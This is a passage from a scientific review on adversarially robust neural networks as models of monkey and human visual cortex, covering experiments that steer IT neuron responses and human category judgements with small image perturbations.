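$$\frac{w\cdot\hat w}{\lVert\hat w\rVert_2}.$$

The variances appear only in the first expression. For example, suppose a coarse pattern has variance 1 and a fine pattern has variance 0.0001, with true weights of 1 and 0 and fitted weights of 1 and 3. The model explains 99.9% of the variance in responses to photographs, but a perturbation designed with it puts nine-tenths of its squared length into the fine pattern, which the site ignores. The model predicts that the response will change by 3.16, but it changes by only 0.32. The best perturbation of the same length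 would have changed it by 1.

Ordinary regression tends to make this kind of error. In a least-squares fit to $n$ images with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the error variance of weight $k$ is $\sigma^2/(n\lambda_k)$. In the example, the fine pattern's weight has 10,000 times the error variance of the coarse pattern's, yet both errors add the same amount, $\sigma^2/n$, to the prediction error. Penalizing large weights, as in ridge regression, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

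The theory also explains why Wang and colleagues found that some models that could not drive neurons could still predict which images made by other models would work. Images from the better models stay closer to ordinary photographs, where even the weaker models predict accurately. The theory is a simplification, because real networks and neurons are not linear. Still, it suggests that robust training may help in part by making a network stop responding to faint, fine patterns, which gives regression less opportunity to assign them large weights.

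### Comparing brain models by their gradients

McNeal and Ratan Murty compared brain models using existing scans of four people looking at photographs. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers modelled three regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or scenes, using 14 standard networks and ResNet50s trained at several budgets. They fitted and tuned each model with 485 photographs and tested it on 515 others.

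Prediction accuracy hardly distinguished the standard models. Their sensitivity to perturbations of length 5 varied much more, and robust models were far less sensitive. To compare the directions in which different models were vulnerable, the researchers computed the matrix

$$J=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x},$$

which gives the rate at which each of 50 predicted voxel responses $r$ changes with each pixel value. The singular vectors of $J$ list the image changes that alter the whole response pattern most, in order of strength. Between standard models, the leading directions were almost perpendicular. Robust models overlapped more with one another, and their perturbations transferred better.

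The robust models shared an architecture and a training method, so their agreement with each other does not prove that they agree with the brain. McNeal and Ratan Murty say that their predictions still need testing in new experiments. Part of their argument assumes that a change people cannot see should barely affect brain responses. But Guo and colleagues recorded altered firing in IT cortex for perturbations of length 1, where people could barely tell the images apart. A model can therefore be less sensitive than the brain, so low sensitivity alone does not make it brain-like.

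Training a network for robustness may make it worse at predicting brain data. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) tested changes of at most 3 grey levels per pixel value, which limits the length of the whole change to 4.6 for 224 by 224 images. The encoding models all predicted held-out responses with correlations above 0.46 but were highly sensitive to these changes. Robust training reduced the sensitivity but also made the predictions less accurate.

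How much accuracy robust models lose seems to depend on the details of the study. In their later paper, McNeal and Ratan Murty describe the robust models' accuracy as similar to that of standard ones, and Prince and colleagues found almost no difference at many of their IT sites. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some loss would be unsurprising, because fragile features carry information about what a photograph contains and so can help predict a site's response to photographs even if the site does not use them.

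The test stimuli matter too. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) reports that robustness improved predictions across human auditory cortex when the test used controversial stimuli. Making the models more robust may also take less computation than retraining the network. When McNeal and colleagues limited each voxel's model to a few of a network's features, the models became more robust, with a median improvement of up to 51%, and kept their accuracy.

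### Robust networks still differ from people

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed. They asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' categories. Each of the four classifiers matched individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched individual answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

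The first figure is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The two classifiers gave opposite answers on every picture, so each human answer agreed with exactly one of them, and the average had to be about 50%. The result does show that none of the four models was clearly closer to people than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

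A network can also differ from people by ignoring differences that people notice. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated images that produced the same activity as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. When they matched activity at a late stage, people often could not recognise the resulting images. This can happen even with a network that passes a test with small perturbations.

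### Larger, smoother changes as a rival explanation

The success of robust guide models may have a simpler explanation. Their gradients are shallower, so a search needs a larger perturbation to reach the same predicted response, and the resulting change is smoother and easier to see. Perhaps IT neurons respond more to any large, smooth change, and the network's learned features hardly matter.

The comparison by Prince and colleagues is open to this objection, because they matched the perturbations on predicted response but not on size. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that robust models needed substantially larger perturbations for the same predicted effect, so the robust model's images in the monkey experiment probably also differed more from the originals.

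Size alone cannot explain the whole result, because the robust model's images moved firing both up and down in the predicted order. A large change unrelated to a site's preferences would not do that. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments with people, perturbations from ResNet50s trained at budgets of 1, 3 and 10 also outperformed perturbations of equal length from a standard ResNet50. Guo and colleagues' perturbations outdid random noise, and they changed IT responses more than blending the image toward one from another category did. This advantage held at a length of 1, where visibility is an unlikely explanation. But the perturbations in that comparison all came from a robust model, so it does not show how well a standard model's perturbations would have done.

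Smoothness is harder to rule out. Wang and colleagues note that the models that failed at control tended to produce fine-grained changes, which affect neurons less. Yuan and colleagues changed people's judgements using standard networks, but they allowed large perturbations and penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. Shuffled noise is a poor control for smoothness because shuffling makes a smooth perturbation fine-grained. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned*, report that a bias toward coarse patterns emerges in brain-aligned networks but does not explain their robustness. That result concerns the robustness of networks and does not show what makes a perturbation change a neuron's response.

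To separate the explanations, an experimenter could test three perturbations of equal length on the same sites. The first would come from a robust model. The second would come from a standard model and be filtered to match the first one's mix of coarse and fine detail. The third would be the robust perturbation with its spatial phases scrambled, which preserves that mix but destroys any object parts. If the filtered standard perturbation worked as well as the robust one, robust training would matter mainly because it smooths the gradient. If the scrambled one did too, the features would hardly matter. If only the original robust perturbation changed the site's response as predicted, the features would be responsible. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Prince and colleagues report this comparison.

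## Effects on individual sites in monkey IT cortex

Guo and colleagues used their robust ResNet50 to measure how much a very small change to a photograph could alter the firing of a single IT site. Earlier studies of IT neurons had used much larger changes, such as moving, resizing or scrambling an object. Guo and colleagues had thought it unlikely that these neurons, about six processing stages into the visual system, would respond to changes that people can barely see.

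### Six days of recording from one monkey

The monkey saw each picture for 100 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen for 100 milliseconds, and the team counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. One electrode array sat in the central part of IT cortex and another in the anterior part. The paper reports results for 21 sites but does not describe how the team chose them from the arrays' 198 channels.

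On the first day of the six-day closed loop, the team used 1,000 clean photographs, one from each ImageNet category. On the last day, the monkey saw 882 perturbed images at each budget (42 per site), each at least twice. The main results come from that day, when the model was at its best.

### Normalized sensitivity

Let $r_i(x)$ be the response of site $i$ to a clean image $x$. Its sensitivity at that image is the largest response change that any perturbation within the budget $\varepsilon$ can produce:

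$$s_i(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\,\lvert r_i(x+\delta)-r_i(x)\rvert .$$

Averaging over clean images and dividing by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean images, gives the normalized sensitivity:

$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[s_i(x,\varepsilon)\right]}{\sigma_i}.$$

If a site's responses to photographs follow a bell curve, its responses to two photographs picked at random differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. A value of 1 is therefore nearly as large as the average change from replacing the picture with a random one.

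Nobody can compute this maximum for a real site, because that would require the site's true gradient. The experimenters can only test perturbations that their model generates, so their measurements give a lower bound on the maximum.

Noise could still push the estimate above the true value. Suppose a site fires at 100 spikes per second, its spike counts have a variance equal to their mean, and the perturbation does nothing at all. With two presentations of each image, the average responses to the clean and perturbed versions would still differ by about 25 spikes per second. To avoid counting this as an effect, Guo and colleagues used the signs that the previous day's model $f_i$ had predicted. Over $M$ images, their estimate is

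$$\hat s_i=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\operatorname{sign}\!\big(f_i(x_j+\delta_j)-f_i(x_j)\big)\,\big(r_i(x_j+\delta_j)-r_i(x_j)\big).$$

The noise cancels out because it has no connection with a prediction from the day before, while wrong predictions can only lower the estimate.

### IT sites compared with network units

For comparison, the team measured the same quantity in units of three networks: a standard ResNet50, a robust ResNet50, and a robust WideResNet50-4, which is a wider version of the same architecture. Both robust networks had a training budget of 3. The team used units from the layer just before the category scores. They had the true gradients for these networks and searched much harder than they could in the monkey. For each unit, they ran the search from 100 random starting points with 250 steps each, looked for both increases and decreases, and kept the best result. They also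 began each search with twice the permitted budget before shrinking it, which helped to find stronger perturbations.

The responses of units in the standard network changed by more than ten times their normal variation, on average. IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, and units in the two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

The sensitivity estimates for the sites are lower bounds, so a better model of the monkey's IT cortex could only raise them. Higher estimates would widen the gap between the sites and the robust units, so the finding that the robust units are at least as robust as the sites would still hold. They would also narrow the gap between the sites and the standard units, so the sites are at most ten times less sensitive than those units. The model's accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show how close the estimates are to the true values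 because, as Wang and colleagues argue, good prediction does not guarantee good control.

The estimated effect rose as the model improved, growing 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days at a budget of 1. Some of this growth may come from the way the team calculated the effect. If all response changes were the same size, the estimate would be 40% of the true effect when the model predicted their direction correctly 70% of the time, and 80% when it was correct 90% of the time. An improvement in accuracy from 70% to 90% would therefore double the estimate even if the perturbations had not become stronger. Guo and colleagues do not separate how much of the growth came from better perturbations and how much from better predictions of direction.

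The average effect is unlikely to come from a few unusual sites, because the effect increased significantly at all 21 sites as the budget rose from 1 to 10. At three sites, the team also tested 100 photographs with ten repeats each to estimate the effect for each photograph more precisely. The effect increased with the budget for most of these photographs. Effective perturbations therefore seem to exist near almost any photograph, as they do for artificial networks.

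### How fair the comparison is

The 2022 conference programme lists the paper as *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations*. In the published title, Guo and colleagues wrote "may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations". The more cautious wording better suits an experiment with 21 sites in one animal, because a small difference in ranking could depend on several choices the team had to make.

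One of these involves the division by $\sigma_i$. Some such division is unavoidable, but the standard deviation is a poor measure of a unit's range when its responses are lopsided. A unit that outputs 0 for half of all photographs and 10 for the rest has a standard deviation of 5, so a perturbation that moves it from 0 to 10 has a normalized size of 2. A unit that outputs 10 for only one photograph in a hundred and 0 for the others has a standard deviation of about 1, so the same move has a normalized size of 10. If network units and IT sites differ in how selectively they respond, the comparison partly reflects that difference.

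The monkey's responses also contain trial-to-trial noise, which the model units' responses do not. Guo and colleagues do not say whether they removed it from $\sigma_i$. If they didn't, $\sigma_i$ is too large and the sites look less sensitive than they are. The effect could be substantial, because Gaziv and colleagues accepted sites whose responses to two presentations of the same images correlated at only 0.3. For such a site, the standard deviation of responses averaged over two presentations would be about 1.5 times too large. Correcting for this would make the sites look even more sensitive relative to the robust units and bring them closer to the standard units.

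McNeal and Ratan Murty adapted the sensitivity measure to models of human brain scans and found that rescaling the responses did not significantly change their results. This is only mildly reassuring, because all their models predicted the same voxels on the same scale. Guo and colleagues compared neurons with artificial units, where the choice of scale can matter much more.

A second difficulty is that each site sums the spikes of several neurons, while a network unit stands alone. A simplified calculation shows how this could affect the result. Suppose a site sums $m$ neurons, each of which responds to a weighted sum of pixel values, and all of them are equally sensitive and equally variable. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the weights of any two neurons, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their responses to photographs. Then

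$$\frac{\tilde s_{\text{site}}}{\tilde s_{\text{neuron}}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)c}{1+(m-1)\rho}}.$$

A site with five neurons, $c=0.2$ and $\rho=0.5$ is 23% less sensitive than each of its neurons. If the two values are swapped, it is 29% more sensitive. Neighbouring neurons could easily have a high $\rho$ and a low $c$ if they prefer similar coarse patterns, which vary a lot between photographs, but different fine details. Single neurons would then be more sensitive than the sites. The published data do not show which case applies. Summing the responses of small groups of similar network units, and measuring the sensitivity of the sums, would make the comparison fairer.

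The choice of layer raises a similar problem. In the team's model screen, the first block of the network's last stage matched IT cortex best. The sensitivity comparison instead used units from the end of that stage, after the network had averaged each feature over all 49 positions in the picture. One argument for this choice is that IT cortex and the averaged layer both come just before the signals that identify an object. But averaging changes both how much a perturbation can change a unit's response and how much that response varies between photographs, so units from the better-matching layer might have given a different ranking.

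The networks have also changed since 2022. Reznik and colleagues list the accuracies of robust classifiers under attacks that can change each pixel by up to 4 grey levels. A ResNet-101, similar in design to the networks Guo and colleagues tested, kept 42% accuracy, while Swin-L, a more recent transformer, kept 62%. These figures measure category decisions, not the sensitivity of individual units directly, but current networks might well do better in a comparison.

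None of these problems makes it likely that IT sites are far more robust than the units of robust networks. The finding that they are slightly less robust is much less certain.

### Evidence from other monkeys

The effects may differ between animals. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of the model's predictions depended heavily on the animal and on how reliably its sites responded. No published study appears to have repeated the measurement of normalized sensitivity at fixed budgets in a second monkey.

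The closest work is by Gaziv and colleagues, from the same laboratory. They recorded from three monkeys, used the same kind of robust ResNet50 and counted spikes in the same time window. In one experiment, they perturbed 50 photographs to raise the firing of chosen sites and showed each image about 45 times.

| Target site | Range for clean images (spikes per second) | Average for perturbed images (spikes per second) | Average increase (standard deviations) |
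|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5 |

At two of the sites, the average response to the perturbed images was higher than the response to any clean image. At the third, it was near the top of the natural range. These increases are large, but they cannot extend Guo and colleagues' sensitivity curve, because Gaziv and colleagues limited the side effects on other sites instead of fixing an $l_2$ budget. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, based on looking at the pictures rather than on a detection test.

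In experiments at Harvard, Prince and colleagues raised and lowered the firing of ten sites in two macaques in the predicted order. These experiments and Wang's larger study of five macaques independently confirm that a robust guide model can steer neurons in other animals. Neither measured the smallest perturbation that has an effect.

### Whether people could see the changes

Guo and colleagues tested how visible the perturbations were by recruiting 50 people online, who completed about 138,000 trials in total. On each trial, a person saw two pictures for 100 milliseconds each, separated by 100 milliseconds of grey, and had up to ten seconds to say whether the pictures were completely identical.

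People saw each perturbed image and its clean version in four kinds of trial: perturbed then clean, clean then perturbed, perturbed twice, and clean twice. Someone who guessed, or who always gave the same answer, would therefore be right half the time. The researchers also included pairs of entirely different photographs to check that people were paying attention, and people answered 97.4% of these correctly.

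At a budget of 1, accuracy was 51%. Guo and colleagues give no margin of error, so this may not differ from chance. If the figure is accurate, people noticed the change on only about 2% to 4% of the trials that contained one, depending on how they answered when they saw no difference. The same perturbations measurably changed the monkey's IT responses.

The task made detection easier in one way, since people only had to notice some difference and did not have to say what it was. But detection was harder because the pictures were brief, the grey gap hid any flicker between them, and people used their own monitors at home. Someone who could switch back and forth between the two versions might do better. McNeal and Ratan Murty report that a perturbation length of 5 was also below the detection threshold in their pilot data, which would make several of Guo and colleagues' stronger perturbations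 undetectable too, although pilot data are weak evidence.

### What happens to a preferred category

Neuroscientists have long described IT neurons by what excites them most, such as faces or hands. Few still think of a single neuron as a detector for one kind of object, but many regard the ranking of its responses to different objects as important and stable. A stable ranking could help the brain recognise an object under changing conditions.

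Guo and colleagues tested how stable a site's ranking of image categories is. They used each site's responses to unaltered photographs to identify the ImageNet categories that made it fire most and least strongly. They then perturbed photographs from a non-preferred category, such as dogs for one site, to raise the site's firing.

At a budget of 10, or about 6.6 grey levels per pixel value, the perturbed images drove 17 sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for clean images from the preferred categories. The paper does not explain why this analysis covers 17 sites when the sensitivity results cover 21. If the 216 figure comes from the same responses used to pick the categories, it is probably slightly too high, because the largest of 1,000 noisy averages tends to be inflated by chance. That bias would understate the difference between perturbed and clean images,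 so it would not explain the result.

The paper gives two averages for the budget at which a non-preferred image matches the preferred level. The main text gives slightly over 2.5, while the figure caption gives 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and 2.5 for the example site. The main text's average seems to be the example site's value, used by mistake, so 4.0 is the safer figure. It corresponds to 2.6 grey levels per pixel value.

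Either figure is small next to the distance of about 130 between two unrelated photographs. Such small changes could be enough if the site's response depended on a single direction in pixel space. A budget of 4 would then mean that the site's preferred and non-preferred images lie only about 4 apart along that direction. The images would differ greatly in other ways, but those differences would not affect its response. The site could therefore rank categories consistently across ordinary photographs, even though a small change in the right direction would reverse the ranking.

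Guo and colleagues report that the images that strongly excited a site did not usually look like members of its preferred category. They judged this by eye and did not ask other people to name the images. If they are right, the perturbations did not work by adding a faint picture of the preferred object. They conclude that category selectivity is not a "locally stable functional property" of a single site.

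A site's preference still summarizes how it responds to ordinary photographs, where such perturbations almost never occur by chance. But this conclusion undermines the inference that a preferred object is present when one site fires strongly. Whatever reads out IT cortex must therefore rely on more than one site if perception is to stay stable. The conclusion also suggests that image features describe a site better than categories do. Karantzas (2026) applies this approach outside IT cortex, including in mice, and describes each neuron by a continuous axis from features that excite it weakly to features that excite it strongly.

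A neuron's preference can also change within a single response. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), a news report on a study by Shi and others, describes neurons in face-selective areas of the macaque brain that first respond to images of any object, then rapidly switch to responding only to faces. Guo and colleagues added up all spikes over 100 milliseconds, so we cannot tell from their counts whether a perturbation changes the early part of the response, the later part or both.

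## Steering several IT sites at once

Brain areas that receive signals from IT cortex use input from many neurons at once. To influence those areas predictably, an experimenter has to control a pattern of activity across many sites. This is harder than raising the firing of one site, because a perturbation designed for one site usually changes the responses of others too.

Bashivan and colleagues tried to activate target neurons in area V4 without also activating the neurons around them. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* reports that they recorded from three macaques and used AlexNet to synthesise the images. For most of the neurons they tested, they could increase the target's activity with little increase in the surrounding neurons, according to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. In their 2025 preprint,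 Gaziv and colleagues addressed the same problem in IT cortex, using subtle changes to ordinary photographs instead of synthetic images. They also extended the goal from controlling one site to producing a chosen pattern of activity across several.

### Intended and off-target effects

Suppose an experimenter records from $n$ sites and writes their responses as a list of $n$ numbers. A perturbation $\delta$ changes that list by

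$$\Delta = f(x+\delta)-f(x).$$

The goal is a direction $\hat u$, which is another list of $n$ numbers, scaled to length 1. The direction $(1,0,\dots,0)$ means "raise site 1 and leave the others alone". Equal positive entries for three sites and zeros elsewhere mean "raise these three by the same amount". The intended effect $m$ is the part of the change that lies along the goal, and the off-target effect $q$ measures everything else:

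$$m=\Delta\cdot\hat u,\qquad q=\frac{\lVert \Delta-m\hat u\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

Unwanted change can occur in any of the $n-1$ directions at right angles to the goal, so dividing its total size by $\sqrt{n-1}$ gives its typical size in each direction.

Raising one site without changing another can weaken the intended effect, as an imaginary two-pixel image shows. Site 1 has pixel weights $(1, 0)$, site 2 has weights $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the goal is to raise site 1 alone. The step $(1, 0)$, along site 1's gradient, raises site 1 by 1 but also raises site 2 by 0.8. The equally long step $(0.6, -0.8)$ leaves site 2 unchanged, since $0.8\times0.6-0.6\times0.8=0$, but it raises site 1 by only 0.6, which is 40% less.

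The more similar the two sites are, the less a step of a given length can raise site 1 without changing site 2. If the cosine of the angle between their weights is $c$, the best step of length 1 that leaves site 2 unchanged raises site 1 by $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. This is 0.6 for $c=0.8$ and only 0.31 for $c=0.95$.

### The objective

Gaziv and colleagues searched for the perturbation that makes the following quantity as small as possible, using the model's predictions for $m$ and $q$:

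$$\mathcal L=\left(1-\frac{m}{t}\right)^2+\lambda\,\max(0,\;q-b).$$

- $t$ is a target for the intended effect. They set it to 1,000 standard deviations, which no perturbation can reach, so a larger $m$ always lowers the first term.
- $b$ is the off-target allowance, between 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations. The second term is zero as long as $q$ stays within it.
- $\lambda$ is the penalty for exceeding the allowance, set to 1,000,000.

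With these values, raising $m$ from 3 to 4 lowers the first term by about 0.002, while exceeding the allowance by 0.01 adds 10,000. The allowance therefore works as a hard limit, so the search increases $m$ only while $q$ stays within it. A larger allowance generally permits a larger intended effect. The researchers typically ran 5,000 gradient steps per image.

IT sites differ in how much their responses vary, and their responses to photographs are correlated, so Gaziv and colleagues transformed the responses to give each new coordinate a standard deviation of 1 across photographs and make the coordinates uncorrelated. In these units, a change is large if photographs rarely produce it. For example, if two sites each have a standard deviation of 1 and their responses correlate at 0.8, raising both responses by 1 is a change with a length of 1.05 in the new coordinates, while raising only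 one of them by 1 has a length of 1.67.

The researchers estimated the transformation for the recorded responses from only about 50 photographs. For ten sites with bell-shaped responses, sampling error would make a change look about 14% longer than it is, but would distort the ratio of intended to off-target effect less. In two experiments they designed the images using a simpler scaling for each site separately, but still analysed the results in the transformed units. They report that their conclusions hardly depended on this choice.

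### What the monkeys' sites did

Gaziv and colleagues ran their two-day cycle of fitting and testing in three monkeys, each with two or three arrays of 96 electrodes in IT cortex. Most electrodes did not respond reliably enough to pictures, so each experiment used only about ten sites. Of the six experiments, one had single-site goals, four had more general directions and one had simulated eye movements. The researchers typically showed each image 40 times, in random order.

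The increases of 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations at three target sites came from the single-site experiment. For the general directions, the team started with the 637 possible goals that raise between one and five of ten sites equally, and ranked them by the size of the effect the model predicted within the allowance. Across the directions they tested in the monkeys, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations. The ratio of intended to off-target effect was 2.6 to 1 for individual images, and 4.9 to 1 after averaging the response changes over images.

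The researchers call these directions "arbitrary", which is somewhat generous. In three of the four experiments, they tested the eight directions that the model ranked as easiest and the two it ranked as hardest. In the fourth, they sampled ten directions evenly from the whole ranking. Every goal in the pool also consisted only of increases, although many natural differences between two pictures would raise activity at some sites and lower it at others.

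Here $q$ is the typical unwanted change per direction, and ten sites have nine such directions. If the reported ratios use the same scaling as the objective, the total unwanted change is three times $q$. At 2.6 to 1, this is slightly larger than the intended change, so the actual change in the monkey's sites would be about 49 degrees away from the goal, with 43% of its squared length along the goal direction. At 4.9 to 1, the angle would be about 31 degrees and the share 73%. A change in a random direction would have an average share of 10%, so the perturbations clearly steered the population, though imprecisely on a single image.

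Trial-to-trial noise inflates $q$, so Gaziv and colleagues estimated the noise from the repeated presentations and subtracted it. The measured off-target effect still seems to have exceeded the limit that the search had imposed on the predicted effect. Dividing the average intended effect by the average ratio gives an off-target effect of about 1 standard deviation, at least twice that limit.

Averaging over images helps because the unwanted change points in different directions for different photographs and partly cancels, while the intended change stays the same. Averaging over 5 to 10 images nearly doubled the ratio of intended to unwanted change. If the unwanted changes had been unrelated across photographs, the ratio would have risen by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, so part of the side effect is probably the same for every image. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that brain areas that add up signals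 over one or two seconds would benefit from the same cancellation, but they did not record from such areas.

### Simulated eye movements and the MIT logo

Outside the laboratory, people and monkeys move their eyes several times per second. To approximate this, Gaziv and colleagues photographed twelve everyday scenes with a smartphone and cut eight patches from each, as if the gaze had landed on one after another. They showed each patch for about 180 milliseconds, with a 20-millisecond gap, so each scene took 1.6 seconds. The monkey kept its eyes still throughout.

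As a demonstration, the researchers tried to reproduce the MIT logo in the activity of IT cortex. The whole pattern would have needed 91 sites, more than they could reliably use, so they split it into 11 goals for a population of six sites, one for each column of the logo. For each scene they made one unaltered sequence and 11 perturbed ones, giving 144 sequences in all. When they plotted the measured response changes side by side, the logo was clearly recognisable.

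The researchers assembled the picture from columns measured in different presentations, averaging over many of them, so the logo never appeared in any monkey's IT cortex at one moment. The more informative result is that control hardly weakened with simulated eye movements. The intended effect was about 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 in the usual presentation, and the difference was not significant.

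Steering IT sites during real viewing would be much harder, because the team knew every patch in advance and could take as long as it liked to compute the perturbations. A fixation lasts about 200 milliseconds, so at 5,000 steps per image, a computer working live would have 40 microseconds for each step. It would also have to predict where the eyes would land next.

A fixed overlay that worked on every photograph, like a pair of tinted glasses, would avoid this problem, but Gaziv and colleagues had searched for one without success. They also designed seven enhancements in Adobe Photoshop, but the model predicted that these would have much smaller intended effects than its own perturbations, and generally larger side effects. They did not test either alternative on a monkey.

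### What limits the precision

Gaziv and colleagues name correlation between sites as one limit. When two sites respond alike, raising one tends to raise the other, as in the two-site example. Their transformation removes the correlation from the units of measurement, but it cannot remove similarities in how the sites respond to pixels. When they set the allowance to zero, the search found no perturbation with any useful effect, so they had to accept some predicted side effects. This kept the predicted ratio below 10 to 1.

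The search method may partly explain that cap. In the two-site example, a perturbation with no side effects exists, but its intended effect is 40% smaller. With $b=0$, however, any off-target effect triggers the penalty, whose slope is about 500 million times steeper than the first term's. Almost every step would then go toward removing side effects, even if a better perturbation were nearby. Searching only in directions that leave the protected sites unchanged, while correcting for curvature, would show whether the limit comes from the sites themselves.

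Direct electrical stimulation bypasses the eye but is also restricted to certain activity patterns, though for different reasons. *Control of cortical population activity with patterned microstimulation* (2026) describes a method called REACH-Ctrl, which delivers random pulses through several electrodes in macaque prefrontal cortex and uses the responses to work out which population states the pulses can produce. The method steered activity toward chosen targets with high accuracy, but the states it could reach overlapped only partly with those that occur naturally.

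A larger problem in IT cortex is that the model overpredicts the ratio of the intended effect to the side effects. Errors about the target site reduce the intended effect, as they do in single-site control. Errors about the protected sites can add side effects, because a step that leaves a site unchanged in the model may change it in the animal. Suppose the model assigns site 2 the weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ when the true ones are $(0.8, 0.6)$, an error of 16 degrees. The search then selects the step $(0.8, -0.6)$ and predicts an increase of 0.8 at site 1 and no change at site 2. Site 2 actually rises by 0.28, so the true ratio is 2.9 to 1.

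Small fitting errors could therefore account for much of the shortfall, since they alone caused a five-fold shortfall in Gaziv and colleagues' simulated monkey. That simulation doesn't show that the network is correct for real animals. Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory to predict which fitted weights are least reliable, given the number of images, the number of model features and the noise in the neurons. They propose keeping synthesised images closer to natural ones and improving closed-loop control. A closed loop would be particularly useful for populations, because each unwanted response that the model failed to predict would be used to correct the weights for that site.

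The monkey experiments also concentrated on increases, which the model predicted to be easier than decreases, so a large part of the possible population patterns remains untested. Nobody else appears to have tested population control in IT cortex with small perturbations. Prince et al. and Wang designed images for one recording channel at a time and did not try to hold the others constant.

### How visible the changes are

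Gaziv and colleagues judged by eye that the perturbations were nearly imperceptible, and they give no $l_2$ length in their methods or supplement. The objective limits side effects on recorded sites but has no term for the size of the pixel change, so a perturbation could satisfy that limit and still be easy to see.

The researchers suggest that many different IT states may correspond to the same percept. This requires that the monkey saw the same thing in both versions of a picture, but the animals only had to keep their gaze still, so the experiment did not test whether they could detect a difference. A simple test would be to train a monkey to report any difference between the two versions while recording from the same sites.

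### From ten sites to the rest of the brain

The motivation for this work is partly medical. According to World Wide's lecture abstract *Do contemporary, machine-executable models of primate sensory systems unlock the ability* (2025), IT cortex connects directly to the amygdala, a deep brain structure that may be involved in mood and anxiety. A pattern imposed on IT cortex through the eyes might therefore influence emotional states without surgery or drugs. DiCarlo, the senior researcher in these experiments, discloses in a slide presentation that he is a co-inventor on a US patent for controlling neural responses in deep brain regions.

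Such an application would require far more than ten recorded sites. IT cortex has roughly 10 million neurons, and its activity probably varies along at least 1,000 independent dimensions. The objective limits side effects only at the sites that the experimenter records. In the two-site example, a third site with weights $(0, -1)$ would be unaffected by the original step $(1, 0)$, but the "precise" step $(0.6, -0.8)$ would raise its activity by 0.8, more than the increase at the target. An experimenter who recorded only sites 1 and 2 would miss this change, and control would appear perfect.

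Protecting more sites also weakens the intended effect. If the sites' weights pointed in random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, protecting 9 other sites would reduce the effect at the target by less than 1%. Protecting 500 would reduce it by 29%, and protecting 990 would reduce it by 90%. Real sites resemble one another more than random ones do, so the effect would shrink sooner as protected sites were added. But complete control of IT cortex may not be necessary. If the amygdala responds to only a few combinations of IT activity, an experimenter could aim for those and let the rest vary.

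To find such combinations, researchers need models of the amygdala. Peter, Kim and DiCarlo (2026), in *An image-computable characterization of the non-conditioned linkage of visual drive and valence*, fitted models that predict how sites in the primate amygdala respond to images. Some of these sites also signal valence, meaning whether something is good or bad for the animal. The models predicted which images tended to drive the positive sites and which tended to drive the negative ones. *NeuroVolve* (2025) evolves images toward chosen brain responses, using encoding models of the human visual cortex and the left and right amygdala that were fitted to responses to photographs. Both projects make the amygdala a possible target for image design, but neither shows that a small perturbation of an ordinary photograph can change how a person or a monkey feels.

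## Perturbations that change the category people report

A perturbation can change the activity of IT neurons without changing what anyone sees. Yuan and colleagues tested for both effects by altering pictures of faces, recording how face-selective neurons in two macaques responded to them, and asking people what the same pictures showed.

### Altered faces, shown to monkeys and to people

The team tried to turn human faces into monkey faces, monkey faces into human faces, and brown noise into human faces. They used ten sizes of change, with mean squared errors from 200 to 800. Swapping one picture for another would require a much larger change. A human face and a monkey face typically differed by about 6,500, and even the closest of 250 monkey faces differed from the average human face by about 2,800.

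Several methods competed at each size:

- Interpolation blended the clean image with the closest of 250 pictures from the target category. In another version, the computer shifted, turned and stretched that picture to line it up with the clean image before blending.
- CycleGAN, trained on several hundred faces of each kind, drew a monkey version of a human face, and the team blended the two.
- The ensemble attack raised the target category's score in 14 standard networks at once.
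- The neuron-fitted methods used the team's encoding model of one monkey's neurons. The pattern method aimed for the average response to real monkey faces, and the single-neuron method for a stronger response from one neuron that preferred monkey-like features.

The team trained classifiers to read a category from the recordings, using the neurons' responses to clean faces, and these labelled about 98% of new clean faces correctly. The human participants worked online. They saw each picture for at least a second (the paper gives both 1 and 1.5 seconds) and chose between two answers. Half of the pictures were clean, and the analysis includes only people who classified more than 95% of those correctly.

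At a mean squared error of 800, the neural classifiers labeled 19% of the human faces altered by the pattern method as monkey faces, and people labeled 64% of them that way. The neuron-fitted methods worked best on people, with success rates of 46% to 65%. CycleGAN had the highest success rate on neurons, 21%, but worked much less well on people. Blurring, noise and scrambling led people to answer "monkey" at most 14% of the time, so the designed changes did more than degrade the image.

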